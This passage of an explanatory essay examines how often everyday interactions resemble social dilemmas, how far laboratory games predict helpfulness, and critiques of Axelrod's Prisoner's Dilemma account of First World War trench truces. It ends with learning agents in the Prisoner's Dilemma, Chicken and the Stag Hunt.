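Participants described in a few sentences what each person had done, then answered two questions about each dimension on a five-point scale. For conflict, they rated the statements "Our preferred outcomes in this situation are conflicting" and "We can both obtain our preferred outcomes", with the second scored in reverse.

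They also rated how harmful or beneficial each person's behaviour had been for the other, and these ratings served as the measure of cooperation. This is a looser standard than cooperation in a social dilemma, because people can benefit their partner without giving anything up. For example, someone making a pot of tea for themselves might also pour their partner a cup.

### Mostly compatible interests

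People seldom reported much conflict, rating it above the midpoint of the scale in 7.25% of situations in the couples study and 9.45% in the individuals study. The median rating was 2 out of 5 in both. Most situations also seemed equal in power, with 78.25% of ratings in the couples study and 69.4% in the individuals study exactly at the midpoint. Mutual dependence was moderate, with medians of 3 and 4. People said their own behaviour left the other person worse off only about 5% of the time. They said the other person's behaviour left them worse off in about 5% of situations in the couples study and 7% in the individuals study.

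Interactions with strangers involved somewhat more conflict (2.41 on average) than those with romantic partners (2.10), and people felt less powerful with their supervisors than with anyone else. But relationship type explained only about 1% of the variation on each dimension. Ratings varied much more between situations than between people, although some of that variation is measurement error.

To check whether the ratings reflected more than one person's impression, the researchers compared partners' ratings of 1,781 situations that both members of a couple had reported. Agreement averaged .81 across the three dimensions, where 1 is perfect agreement. Much of this arises because most situations are alike, so two people who both give the typical answer will agree. After the researchers corrected for that, agreement fell to .33. On conflict alone, the correlation between partners' ratings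 was .30. Columbus and colleagues conclude that partners largely agreed, which seems to overstate their agreement about conflict. They also acknowledge that partners may agree because they have similar personalities or influence each other.

More conflict was associated with less cooperation. When one partner rated the conflict and the other rated how beneficial the first partner's behaviour had been, the standardised coefficient was −.13, meaning that an increase of one standard deviation in conflict went with a decrease of 0.13 standard deviations in cooperation. In the individuals study, where the same person rated both, the coefficient was −.28. A bad mood can affect both ratings when one person gives them, so the smaller figure is probably more reliable, though the samples also differed. Mutual dependence was weakly associated with more cooperation in most of the analyses.

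Power had no overall relationship with cooperation, which surprised the researchers because earlier experiments had found that powerful people concede less. But it did matter in combination with conflict. In highly interdependent situations in the couples study, people cooperated less when there was more conflict, and this relationship was stronger for people with more power than their partner (coefficient −.21) than for people with less (−.12). Such combinations explained at most about an additional 1% of the variation in cooperation.

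### The same people in four laboratory games

People rated these everyday situations after they knew the outcome, and a good outcome may have made a situation seem less conflicted. The researchers therefore also had participants in the individuals study play four games in the laboratory and rate each one before learning the result. Participants played each game once, anonymously, and could earn up to 10 euros from one randomly chosen task.

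Three of the games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt. At least Chicken and the Stag Hunt had different payoffs from the standard tables, because their conflict index was 0.2 instead of 0.1. The fourth, the Maximizing Difference game, is not a social dilemma, because neither greed nor fear gives a player a reason to defect. However, a player who defects against a cooperator gets a higher payoff than the cooperator.

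| Game | Index (−1 = conflict, +1 = agreement) | Average conflict rating (1 to 5) | Participants who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −0.8 | 3.23 | 56.1% |
| Chicken | 0.2 | 3.20 | 78.9% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.2 | 2.25 | 81.8% |
| Maximizing Difference | 0.8 | 2.12 | 89.3% |

Participants saw about as much conflict in Chicken as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though Chicken and the Stag Hunt score the same on the index. Columbus and colleagues suggest that people notice the chance of exploitation ("greed" in social dilemma research), which exists in Chicken but not in the Stag Hunt, more than they notice reasons for distrust ("fear").

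Their choices followed a different pattern, with cooperation in Chicken almost as common as in the Stag Hunt and 23 percentage points more common than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Perceived conflict therefore cannot be the only influence on cooperation. In a separate comparison of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, the researchers estimated that perceived conflict accounted for 44% of the difference in cooperation. The absence of fear is one plausible explanation for the high cooperation in Chicken. Chicken's low payoff for mutual defection also increases the gain from mutual cooperation, which Gächter and colleagues found to matter within the Prisoner's Dilemma.

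The most common daily situation had medium to high mutual dependence, mostly compatible interests and equal power, and its ratings were very close to the average for the Stag Hunt. People gave everyday interactions with strangers an average conflict rating of 2.41, which is also much closer to the Stag Hunt's 2.25 than to the Prisoner's Dilemma's 3.23. *Prosocial and punishment behaviors in everyday life* (Balliet, Molho and colleagues, 2022), a later review by members of the same group, uses this comparison to argue that high-conflict situations between strangers, which are common in laboratory research, make up only a small part of what people experience.

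The ratings support the conclusion that most daily interactions do not feel like a Prisoner's Dilemma, but they don't show that everyday life is a Stag Hunt. Participants gave nearly the same ratings to the Maximizing Difference game, which contains no dilemma, so the most common daily situation resembles both games. The two games differ in whether the better choice depends on what the other person does, and the study did not measure this coordination dimension.

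The difference affects what might help people cooperate. Columbus and colleagues suggest that when interests are compatible, making sure people know each other's intentions may be more effective than making them kinder. That is good advice in a Stag Hunt, where Ada only needs to be confident that Ben will clean, but she doesn't need that confidence if she would rather clean whatever he does.

### What a low conflict rating can mean

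Columbus and colleagues point out that their ratings cannot show the true payoffs. Some situations may have been Prisoner's Dilemmas that people did not experience as such. The researchers suggest this could happen because people value the other person's welfare, expect to meet again, expect the other to cooperate, or know that an institution rewards cooperation.

Suppose Ada and Ben's Saturday has the material consequences of the first table, but Ada reports hardly any conflict. If she cares about Ben's free time as well as her own, she is, in Weibull's terms, playing a different game under the same protocol. If the landlord fines anyone who leaves a room dirty, the material payoffs themselves have changed. If she expects to share the flat for another year, this Saturday's table is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the Saturday is only one round of a repeated game. And if she expects Ben to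 clean, the payoffs are unchanged, and she would still gain a point by going out.

A low rate of reported conflict may partly reflect how well people have dealt with social dilemmas, not just how rarely they face them. The researchers note that even a follower of Hobbes could accept the results on this reading, because modern institutions may have created the compatible interests that people reported. People also choose whom they spend time with, so someone who has stopped lending tools to an unreliable neighbour has no further conflicts about tools to report. Both samples came from the Netherlands, a rich country with strong institutions, and the pattern may differ elsewhere.

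The study also could not count social dilemmas that people face alone. A farmer who gives antibiotics to a healthy herd, or a commuter who drives instead of taking the train, may affect thousands of people without interacting with any of them. In the individuals study, about a third of all responses concerned situations without another person, and the researchers left these out of the analysis. We can therefore learn little from their figures about how often people slightly harm large groups.

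### Whether rare conflicts matter more

Even a small percentage of interactions can add up to several conflicts. In the couples study, 7.25% of the analysed situations amounts to roughly 490 reports from 272 people, or nearly two per person in a week. In the individuals study, the figure was about two and a half. The true numbers were probably higher, since each survey covered only the most recent situation.

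In a pilot study, Columbus and colleagues asked people how important their daily situations were. Importance increased with mutual dependence but had no relationship with conflict. This counts against the idea that the few conflicts had larger consequences than the many easy interactions around them, though people may not recognise at the time which moments will matter later.

In the couples study, after controlling for trust in the previous report, people trusted their partner slightly less after a situation with more conflict (a coefficient of −.05). They trusted their partner more after the partner had behaved cooperatively, and this relationship was stronger when conflict was high (.11) than when it was low (.04). Interdependence theorists call high-conflict situations diagnostic because they reveal how much one person cares about the other. Ada learns little about how much Ben cares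 if he comes to a party he was looking forward to anyway, but she learns more if he gives up the party to help her clean.

People who experienced more conflict on average during the week were also less committed to the relationship a week later, after adjusting for their initial commitment (coefficient −.51, 95% confidence interval −.72 to −.33). However, a relationship already deteriorating could produce both the conflict and the loss of commitment. And because the researchers averaged conflict over the week, their result can't separate the effect of one serious dispute from that of constant minor friction. A single week would also miss most decisions that couples face only every few years, such as whether to move to another city for one partner's job.

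Balliet and colleagues offer a different reason for studying uncommon situations. Cooperation between strangers who have conflicting interests and no prospect of meeting again is hard to explain, so it is a good test of theories. They accept that this work is valuable, but doubt that it will help researchers much to understand most of the helpful behaviour in daily life. This seems fair, because a theory that explains why 56% of people cooperate with a stranger in a Prisoner's Dilemma need not explain why a couple rarely quarrel about dinner.

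### Two people or more

A two-player payoff table also assumes that only two people are involved. For *The prevalence of dyads in social life*, Peperkoorn, Becker and colleagues surveyed 4,124 people in the Netherlands and the United States about their group size in activities such as films, holidays, work projects and conversations. Three of the four surveys covered actual occasions, and the fourth covered preferences. Pairs were the most common group in every activity except restaurant dinners.

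The margin varied widely. In one American survey, 51.7% of cinema visits were in pairs and 15.5% in groups of four. In the Dutch survey, pairs accounted for 24.4% of conversations outside work, and groups of four for 24.3%. For almost every activity, there were also more pairs than predicted by a statistical model in which larger groups are rarer because they are harder to coordinate. The researchers suggest that reciprocity, reproduction and the risk of leaving someone out may also favour pairs, but they did not test these explanations.

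Peperkoorn and colleagues then analysed 7,200 reports from the individuals study, which came from the same week of interactions as the conflict ratings. Of the situations reported, 52.6% involved two people, 18% three, 9.1% four and 8.9% more than eleven.

Two players are the best single choice of group size, but nearly half of social situations involved more than two people. The conflict ratings do not fully reflect this, because participants rated their interdependence with one other person even when others were present. Adding people can change the problem. If Ada shares a flat with one person, she knows who left the bathroom dirty and can respond by neglecting the kitchen. With three flatmates, she may not know who was responsible, and if she stops cleaning, she also punishes those who did their share.

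### Choices in games and helpfulness outside them

Even if a game differs from most daily situations, it might still measure a general tendency to cooperate. If it does, people who cooperate in the laboratory should be more helpful elsewhere. Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?* They recruited 225 psychology students in Belgium and analysed the 178 who completed the study and passed enough attention checks.

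Each student played eight Prisoner's Dilemmas for small amounts of money, each with a different anonymous partner and without learning the partner's choice. The games varied in the ratio (R − P)/(T − S), which is the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, divided by the difference between the payoffs for exploiting a partner and being exploited. This ratio is 1/3 in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. In the games with lower stakes, 75% of students cooperated when the ratio was 0.8 and 48% when it was 0.2. Doubling the stakes made little difference.

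The researchers compared these choices with twelve measures of helpful behaviour. Some came close to real decisions, such as whether the student would leave a name and address to register as a blood donor. Most were questionnaires, about matters such as past donations, environmental habits, political activism or offering a seat to an elderly passenger. The average correlations were:

| | One measure of helpfulness | All twelve combined |
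|---|---|---|
| **One game** | .11 | .18 |
| **Eight games combined** | .17 | .28 |

A single choice is a crude measure because it puts everyone into one of two groups, and a momentary whim can decide which. Adding up several choices cancels out some of this noise, as does adding up several kinds of helpfulness. The share of variation that choices and helpfulness have in common, which is the square of their correlation, rises from about 1% for one game and one measure of helpfulness to about 8% when several of each are combined, so most of the variation remains unexplained.

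The result does not show that a two-player game is especially good at representing how people treat one another. Five of the twelve measures concerned the environment or commuting, where one person's choice affects a large group. A four-player game in which people contributed to a common fund also had a correlation of .28 with overall helpfulness. In another four-player game, where people could take from a common pool, the correlation was only .12 and not statistically significant.

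Earlier results were more discouraging. In Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, participants came to a laboratory on three days of one week. On the first day, they reported how often they had done various helpful things. On the second, they played seven games about sharing, trust and contributions to a group, though not the Prisoner's Dilemma. As they left on the third, they encountered a staged situation in which they could give money or help someone. Their choices in the games explained neither their past behaviour nor what they did in the staged situation. The published version (2019) adds a meta-analysis of earlier research. Haesevoets and colleagues report that the average correlation in it between games and behaviour elsewhere was .14.

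Because each participant played each game once and faced one staged situation, this design could easily miss a modest relationship. In *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, Navarro-Martínez and Wang tracked people's helpful acts every day for two weeks and had them play three games on seven occasions. The games still predicted single acts poorly, but their predictions improved greatly as the researchers combined more acts and more rounds. Games may therefore help identify generally helpful people but be of little use for predicting whether Ben will clean the bathroom this Saturday.

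Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, warn that unless researchers are clear about which behaviour they expect a game to predict, they can explain away a missing correlation by saying the game was never about that behaviour, and justify any correlation they find with a convenient analogy. Their review of 52 papers from leading economics journals covered games about sharing, trust, bargaining or contributions to a group, but not the Prisoner's Dilemma. Of the 34 papers that connected their games to settings outside the laboratory, 32% mentioned social and household interactions, more than any other category. Examples included bargaining within couples, sibling rivalry and friends splitting a restaurant bill.

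Balliet and colleagues describe a result that gives reason to doubt that expectation. Participants in Germany played a trust game with strangers, in which one player decides whether to send money to another, who may return some of it. They then reported on their daily interactions five times a day for five days. Their choices in the game predicted how much they trusted strangers in everyday life, but not how much they trusted people close to them. In the Dutch individuals study, strangers accounted for 10.2% of social situations, while romantic partners, family and friends accounted for 58.5%.

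## Truces in the First World War trenches: how much the Prisoner's Dilemma explains

During the First World War, British and German units on the Western Front often avoided attacking each other between the large battles. A British staff officer touring the trenches was astonished to see German soldiers walking about within rifle range while the British soldiers took no notice. Soldiers called the arrangement "live and let live". Axelrod analysed it as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation*, a chapter from his 1984 book. His analysis became the most famous application of the game to a historical event.

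His evidence came from a 1980 book by the sociologist Tony Ashworth, who had studied diaries, letters and reminiscences from nearly all 57 British divisions, along with some French and German material. Ashworth did not describe the truces in terms of game theory, and critics have since asked what the game adds to his history.

### Battalions as players

Axelrod treats each battalion as a player. A battalion had about a thousand men, half of them in the front line at any time. It was large enough for the enemy to hold it responsible for shots from its stretch of trench, and small enough to control its own men. A battalion defected by shooting to kill and cooperated by deliberately shooting so as to avoid causing damage.

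He argues that the two battalions' payoffs formed a Prisoner's Dilemma. Weakening the enemy would help a battalion survive if headquarters later ordered a major battle in the sector. At any given moment, a battalion therefore did better by causing damage, whether the enemy was holding back (T > R) or not (P > S). But both battalions preferred mutual restraint to mutual killing, which would cost each side men for little relative gain (R > P). They also preferred mutual restraint to taking turns at being attacked (2R > T + S).

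The generals on both sides considered a truce a failure, even when it suited both battalions. The Allies expected Germany to run out of men first, so they counted equal losses as a gain. Axelrod says the war was close to a zero-sum game at the national level.

Trench lines hardly moved, so the same units faced each other for long periods, and the prospect of retaliation could make restraint worthwhile. Two battalions that met only once would have lacked this incentive and shot to kill.

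### How restraint began, lasted and ended

Some truces began at mealtimes, because both sides fetched their rations after dark. By November 1914, men in one British unit had found that hour so quiet that they laughed and talked as they carried their rations back. Other truces began in weather too bad for fighting and continued after it improved. Early in the war, soldiers also arranged truces by shouting or signalling, but commanders court-martialled several men and punished whole battalions, so later truces were mostly unspoken. One soldier wrote that it would be easy to shell the road the Germans used to bring up food, but that the Germans would then do the same to the British.

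Both sides took care to show that they were holding back by choice. German snipers showed their accuracy by firing at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it. If one side went too far, the other often answered with two or three shots for every one. About every eight days, a battalion changed places with another behind the lines, and the departing men explained the local understandings to the new arrivals. The artillery had less reason to keep the peace, because the enemy could not easily hit back at it. Infantrymen gave treats to the observers for their own artillery and asked them not to start trouble.

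Soldiers also had to hide the truces from their superiors. One British gun fired at seven every evening, so regularly that some Germans crawled out beforehand to watch the shell burst. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent a piece to headquarters whenever it had to prove that it had patrolled no man's land.

According to Axelrod, the truces ended when headquarters began ordering raids, in which ten to two hundred men entered the enemy's trenches to kill or capture soldiers. A battalion could not fake a raid, because prisoners proved that it had succeeded and casualties at least showed that it had been attempted. Headquarters also controlled the size of the raids sent in reply, so battalions could not let the retaliation die down. The British command had started the policy to show the French that it was doing its share, without realising that it was destroying the conditions for the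 truces.

Axelrod found two things in the record that his theory did not include: rituals, such as the evening gun, and ethics. After German shells interrupted a friendly encounter between the two sides, a German soldier climbed onto his parapet, apologised, and blamed "that damned Prussian artillery". Axelrod thought the apology went beyond trying to avoid retaliation. He concluded that cooperation had changed the payoffs by making the two sides care about each other.

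### Whether shooting paid

Joanne Gowa's review of the book, *Anarchy, egoism, and third images* (1986), and the statistician Andrew Gelman's article *Methodology as ideology* (2008) both dispute the payoffs. Gelman argues that a soldier was safer not shooting, because firing a weapon reveals the shooter's position and invites return fire. In a summary for Good Authority, he adds that commanders had to manipulate the situation to make soldiers shoot at all. Marginal Revolution's *No Prisoner's Dilemma on the Western Front* (2005) concludes that the fighting needs explaining, not the restraint.

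Whether soldiers face a Prisoner's Dilemma can depend on the danger of shooting and the punishment for restraint. Suppose the payoffs start as those of a standard Prisoner's Dilemma (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 2), but the danger of return fire lowers the shooter's payoff by 1.5 points whenever he shoots to kill. T falls to 2.5 and P to 0.5. Holding fire is now better whatever the enemy does (3 against 2.5, and 1 against 0.5), so there is no dilemma. Now suppose that headquarters also punishes restraint, lowering the payoff for holding fire by 1 point. R falls to 2 and S to 0, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma again. The payoffs would then have the ranking Axelrod proposed, but only because the soldiers' own generals punished restraint.

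A commenter on Gelman's blog post *Joanne Gowa scooped me by 22 years* (2010) objected that Gelman had ignored repetition, the key to Axelrod's argument. But we only need repetition to explain restraint if shooting was the better choice in a single round, and Gelman denies that it was.

Gelman and Axelrod may disagree partly because they choose different players. Gelman writes about a soldier deciding whether to expose himself, while Axelrod writes about a battalion. A shot could endanger the man who fired it but still help his battalion by weakening the enemy. If so, each battalion also had the problem of getting its own men to fire, which a payoff table with two battalions leaves out.

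### What the game misses

Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, share these doubts about the payoffs, but most of their critique would stand even if Axelrod had ranked them correctly. They look for a causal explanation, an account of what would have happened if the supposed cause had been different. Anyone who explains a truce by the Prisoner's Dilemma is claiming that the soldiers' situation, beliefs, desires and rationality together produced it, and that changing any of these would have changed the result.

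They agree that much of the record fits the Prisoner's Dilemma. Retaliation was limited, displays of force were harmless, experienced soldiers taught newcomers, and truces collapsed when raids became frequent. But they consider consistency with the record far too weak a standard for an explanation, since the law of gravity is also consistent with it.

Other parts of the record do not fit Axelrod's model, which predicts lasting cooperation by assuming that both sides play tit-for-tat. Two such players never break a truce, but breaches were common. Soldiers also often retaliated three for one. If each side had tripled the other's last response, one shell would have led to 3, then 9, then 27. Truces lasted because something stopped this escalation, but nothing in tit-for-tat would have done so. Axelrod suggests that the side that broke the truce might not have escalated further, and that many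 shots missed anyway.

Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about*, sees the same conflict between the historical record and tit-for-tat. He resolves it by adding tolerance or contrition to the strategy and treating the soldiers' actions partly as messages. Axelrod also came to think that tit-for-tat works badly when players misunderstand each other. In his memoir, *A Passion for Cooperation*, he calls this the most important criticism of his work and suggests leaving some defections, perhaps 10%, unpunished.

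Three-for-one retaliation does not look much like that kind of generosity. Contrition fits the trenches better, because a contrite player who has defected by mistake accepts the punishment without hitting back. The German who apologised for the shells seems to have been thinking along similar lines. But contrition is chosen here because it fits the trench record, so it still needs to be tested on other evidence.

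The most serious gap in the Prisoner's Dilemma explanation is that it does not show why many places had no truce. Ashworth estimated that truces existed about a quarter of the time, and most of the front was not at peace even before raids increased. Northcott and Alexandrova point out that the game does not explain why one sector was quiet and another was not. Constant defection by both sides is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so the theory allows both outcomes without predicting which will occur.

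Truces occurred overwhelmingly between ordinary units, which Ashworth explained by the different attitudes and incentives of elite units. He attributed breaches to conflicting incentives within each army, such as those of gunners and infantrymen, and to hotheads whom their comrades could not always control. Raids ended truces, but so did tunnelling under enemy trenches and tension between frontline soldiers and other troops.

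Ashworth also described a tactic that involved four groups with different interests, the infantry and gunners on each side, so modelling it takes more than two players. Infantrymen under shellfire could not easily stop the enemy's gunners, so they persuaded their own gunners to shell the enemy's infantry, who then pressed their own side's gunners to stop. This worked better than shelling the enemy's guns.

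Northcott and Alexandrova credit Ashworth with explaining where truces arose, why soldiers broke them and how they ended. They also credit him with understanding reciprocity, the part that the game describes best. The soldiers understood it too, but both they and Ashworth thought it so obvious that they mentioned it only briefly or took it for granted.

A model can leave out tunnelling and still explain something important. Leaving out the sectors where no truce formed matters more, because Axelrod set out to explain how the system started, how it lasted, why it broke down, and why it was typical of this war but of few others. A theory that cannot distinguish a quiet sector from a violent one does not explain how truces started, and it explains how they lasted only for the sectors where one had already begun.

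### Why they think the failure is general

Northcott and Alexandrova admit that one case does not prove much, but they argue that Axelrod's analysis of the trenches is the most famous detailed application of the Prisoner's Dilemma to events outside the laboratory, and perhaps the best. They report that almost 16,000 articles about the Prisoner's Dilemma had appeared since 1960. Most of the work they surveyed develops the theory or reports experiments, and very little examines a real situation closely. "Nasty" strategies often did better than tit-for-tat in later simulations, but nobody used the improved theory to reanalyse the trenches.

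They find the same problem in biology. In 1995, Clements and Stephens wrote that there was no evidence of unrelated animals cooperating where the payoffs were known to form a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a 2002 review, Johnson and colleagues accepted one example, an RNA virus, but doubted several well-known ones, including fish that approach a predator together to inspect it.

Axelrod's favourite application in *A Passion for Cooperation* is to sticklebacks. Manfred Milinski put a stickleback near a dummy pike and used a mirror to give it an apparent companion. The stickleback usually went closer to the pike when the companion seemed to keep up than when it seemed to hang back. This is good evidence that sticklebacks respond to what a companion does, but weaker evidence that they face a Prisoner's Dilemma, which also requires that a fish gain by hanging back whatever its companion does.

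Northcott and Alexandrova do not think laboratory experiments account for what the Prisoner's Dilemma leaves unexplained. The experiments typically vary things outside the payoff table, such as how the experimenter labels the game or whether the players are friends, so the results show what researchers must add to the table to predict behaviour, even under controlled conditions.

Northcott (2025) gives a broader reason in the introduction to *Science for a Fragile World*. He thinks most relations that social scientists care about are "fragile", meaning that they hold only unpredictably. A success in one place gives little reason to expect another elsewhere, so researchers have to establish each application separately. By contrast, physicists trust Coulomb's law, which describes the force between electric charges, even when other forces hide its effect, because experiments have shown that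 it holds reliably. Northcott still holds that only local historical work explains the trench truces.

The general claim is less secure than the one about the trenches. Northcott and Alexandrova concede that proving it would take an exhaustive survey. They also set aside whether another game, such as the Stag Hunt, would often fit better, although they doubt that more models of this kind would be worth the effort.

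### Defences of the model

A model can be useful if it suggests what to look for. Someone with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in mind would ask whether the same units kept meeting and whether each could see what the other had done and retaliate. Answering those questions would mean studying troop rotation, harmless displays of marksmanship and raids. Northcott and Alexandrova accept that the game has prompted useful research on other subjects, such as entrepreneurs and their investors.

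They deny that it did so here, because the soldiers already understood the logic. One soldier wrote a short story about it. The British have orders to raid, so one of them takes a stray German dog to the German trench and offers it, along with some money, in exchange for a volunteer prisoner. The Germans refuse, but offer the body of a soldier who has just died if the British call off the raid and bury him decently. Headquarters gets its proof and nobody is hurt.

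Northcott and Alexandrova add that the game draws attention away from how truces began, how breaches were controlled, and the role of ethics. This second reply seems stronger than the first. A soldier's understanding of reciprocity in his own sector would not necessarily help a political scientist recognise it in arms control. However, Northcott and Alexandrova also argue that Ashworth's book already contained the general lessons Axelrod drew, including that enemies can cooperate without becoming friends.

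A more modest defence is that the game explains why reciprocity could keep a truce going, though perhaps not where one would begin. Northcott and Alexandrova reply that if the explanation fails, a feeling of insight has no value of its own, except perhaps as a source of ideas. They had already argued in *It's just a feeling* (2013) that economic models do not explain and that we should distrust the intuition that they do.

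Currie (2026) makes a better case for partial explanation in *Science for a Fragile World*, a review of Northcott's book. He argues that a simple model can explain a general pattern even if each case also depends on many local causes. Natural selection, for instance, helps explain why living things have adaptations, although chance and constraints on development affect every one. In the trenches, reciprocity might similarly explain why truces appeared in so many places, while unit type explained which sectors were quiet. Currie does not discuss the trenches, and applying his argument to them would first require finding a pattern across sectors that reciprocity explains better than other explanations do.

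Another review of the book, Clarke's (2026) *Robert Northcott's Science for a Fragile World*, is more sympathetic to the critique. Clarke agrees that showing how a game could have produced an outcome gives little reason to prefer that explanation to countless others. But he objects that Northcott does not explain how evidence from a single case supports a conclusion about causes. That matters here because Ashworth's explanation has to meet the same standard. If elite units also served in more dangerous sectors, for example, their attitudes might not have been what prevented truces.

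Some economists would define the soldiers' preferences by their choices alone, not their thoughts. The Prisoner's Dilemma explanation would then be only that the soldiers would not have cooperated if they had met just once. Northcott and Alexandrova accept that this is a real causal claim, but say the predicted behaviour still does not match the historical record. They also think this approach would discard most of Ashworth's explanation, which relies on fear, credibility and trust.

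The table might also be useful as advice, even if real battalions did not reason as the model assumes. Two battalions in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with no known end would do well to hold their fire while remaining ready to retaliate. Northcott and Alexandrova answer that this advice is good only if the situation is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version where return fire reduces the shooter's payoff by 1.5 points and headquarters does not punish restraint, a battalion under attack gets 1 point by holding its fire and only 0.5 by shooting back. An enemy who understands these payoffs would hold its fire even without the threat of retaliation.

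Advice drawn from the Prisoner's Dilemma can sometimes work even when the game misdescribes the situation. According to *A Passion for Cooperation*, an infantry officer in Iraq learned from Axelrod's work not to be the first to defect. When his soldiers approached a possibly hostile village, he had them put their rifles behind their necks, and the encounter stayed peaceful. If both sides wanted peace but feared an attack, this was closer to a Stag Hunt than to a Prisoner's Dilemma. The officer's signal made sense because it reduced the villagers' fear.

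Axelrod does not seem to have answered Northcott and Alexandrova directly. The criticisms he discusses in his memoir concern misunderstandings, the many possible equilibria of repeated games, and a rival strategy. He writes there that he chose the trenches as an illustration from a huge number of possible historical events, and did not expect the example to convince people. But many readers took it as compelling evidence that his theory applied to the real world. His 1984 chapter encouraged this reading. In it, he promised to use the theory to explain the truces and concluded that their origins, maintenance and destruction were all "consistent with" it.

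### What would count as a prediction

Axelrod ranked the payoffs after he knew how the soldiers had behaved, when the theory could fit almost any outcome. A quiet sector can be described as the cooperative equilibrium, a violent one as the equilibrium where both sides always defect, a breach as a mistake, and an apology as a sign that the payoffs have changed. Any of these descriptions may be correct, but if all of them are available afterwards, no record from the trenches could have counted against the model. The payoff table then describes the truces in a way that makes them easier to compare with other cases, but it does not show why they happened.

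To make a prediction that could fail, a researcher would have to settle the payoffs and strategies before looking at the behaviour. The payoffs can be checked separately. Axelrod's ranking assumes that a battalion gained by weakening the enemy before a major battle, so battalions that did more damage in quiet periods should have lost fewer men in the next major battle, if other conditions were similar. Gelman's account implies that the men who fired suffered more casualties soon afterwards.

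Departures would provide another test. If a battalion expected to leave for good and did not care about its successors, the Prisoner's Dilemma implies that it should have started shooting just before it left, much as Alchian defected near the end of the RAND experiment. If shooting was simply dangerous, the battalion should have stayed quiet until the end. Departing battalions often explained the truce to their replacements, but this does not settle the matter, because they may have expected to return or wanted to protect the new men.

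The raids are only limited evidence for the repeated game. The game implies that forced attacks would destroy a truce, and this could have proved false. But many soldiers foresaw the same result before the policy began, without any game theory, and Gelman's account also implies more fighting when commanders force men to attack. A better test would compare units of the same type that had faced each other for different lengths of time. The game would gain support if longer contact made truces more likely among ordinary units. If only the type of unit mattered, Ashworth's explanation would be enough.

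Ashworth relied mainly on British sources, so French and German records could provide fresh evidence if researchers wrote down their predictions first. When Northcott and Alexandrova published their critique, nobody had tried to find out which strategy best described the soldiers' behaviour.

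## Self-interested and moral learning agents in the three games

Nobody can be sure what the soldiers in the trenches valued, so it is hard to say what game they were playing. Learning programs avoid this difficulty because their designer chooses both the number a program is set to increase and the rule by which it changes its behaviour. We can predict what behaviour two such programs should settle into in each of the three games, then run them to check the prediction.

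### Where self-interest leads a simple learner

Suppose Ada and Ben are two programs with no memory of earlier Saturdays. Ada cooperates with probability p and Ben with probability q. After each round, each program moves its own probability a little in the direction that raises its average payoff.

If Ben cooperates, switching from defection to cooperation changes Ada's payoff by R − T. If he defects, it changes her payoff by S − P. Her average gain from cooperating is therefore

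q(R − T) + (1 − q)(S − P).

This is the gain from going all the way from never cooperating to always cooperating, so raising p by 0.1 brings a tenth of it. The formula is greed and fear with a minus sign, weighted by how likely Ben is to cooperate or defect. The same switch changes Ben's payoff by q(R − S) + (1 − q)(T − P). With the standard tables, this gives:

| Effect of Ada's cooperation | On Ada | On Ben |
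|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1 | 2 |
| Chicken | 1 − 2q | 4 − 2q |
| Stag Hunt | 2q − 1 | 2 + 2q |

Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, analysed this learning rule for all games with two players and two choices. They assumed that each player knows the table and the other's current probability, and proved that the probabilities either settle at a Nash equilibrium or keep changing while the average payoffs approach those of an equilibrium. The probabilities can keep changing forever only if one player's gain from cooperating rises as the other cooperates more, while the other player's gain falls as the first cooperates more. This can't happen in symmetric tables like these three, so the probabilities settle.

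The equilibrium that the proof guarantees may be bad for both players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ada's gain from cooperating is −1 whatever Ben does, so she always moves towards defection, and so does he. Her average payoff is 2 − p + 2q, so if both start at 1/2, each averages 2.5 points. When Ada lowers her probability of cooperating to 0.4, she gains 0.1 points and Ben loses 0.2. When Ben does the same, he gains 0.1 and she loses 0.2, which leaves both 0.1 points worse off than at the start. Each can still gain by cooperating less, so they continue until both always defect and get 2 points each.

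In Chicken, Ada moves towards cooperation if Ben cooperates less than half the time, and towards defection if he cooperates more than half the time. If she starts with a 0.51 probability of cooperating and he starts with 0.49, she becomes slightly more cooperative and he slightly less. These changes reinforce each other until she always cleans and he never does. They approach the equilibrium in which each cooperates half the time only if they start with exactly the same probability.

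In the Stag Hunt, each player's cooperation encourages the other's. With the standard payoffs, both end up cooperating if their starting probabilities of cooperating add up to more than 1, and both end up defecting if the sum is less than 1. If the starting probabilities are random, the two results are equally likely. Mutual cooperation is less likely in the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of the game (R = 4, S = 0, T = P = 3), where the gain from cooperating is 4q − 3 and q is the other player's probability of cooperating. The starting probabilities must add up to more than 1.5, which happens in one in eight random starts.

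### What an independent learner overlooks

Ada calculates as if q were fixed. An agent that learns this way, as if the other player were part of its environment, is called an independent learner.

Suppose that whenever Ada raised p, Ben raised q by k times as much. Her gain from cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma would then be −1 + 2k, which is positive if k is above 1/2. Between two programs without memory, k is zero, because Ben's gain from cooperating is −1 whatever Ada does. If Ben has a memory, he can choose to clean next Saturday only if Ada cleans today, so her cooperation can affect his.

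Memory does not remove the problem entirely. An independent learner can discover how the other player currently reacts, but it treats those reactions as permanent, even though the other player is also learning, partly in response to the first player's behaviour. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) mention this as one reason why independent learners struggle to find cooperative behaviour when interests partly conflict.

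### Six kinds of agent

In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) gave their learning agents a memory of one round. They used the standard payoff table for each of the three games and paired six types of agent in every combination, including each type with itself. One type was selfish, and the other five received rewards based on simple versions of moral theories.

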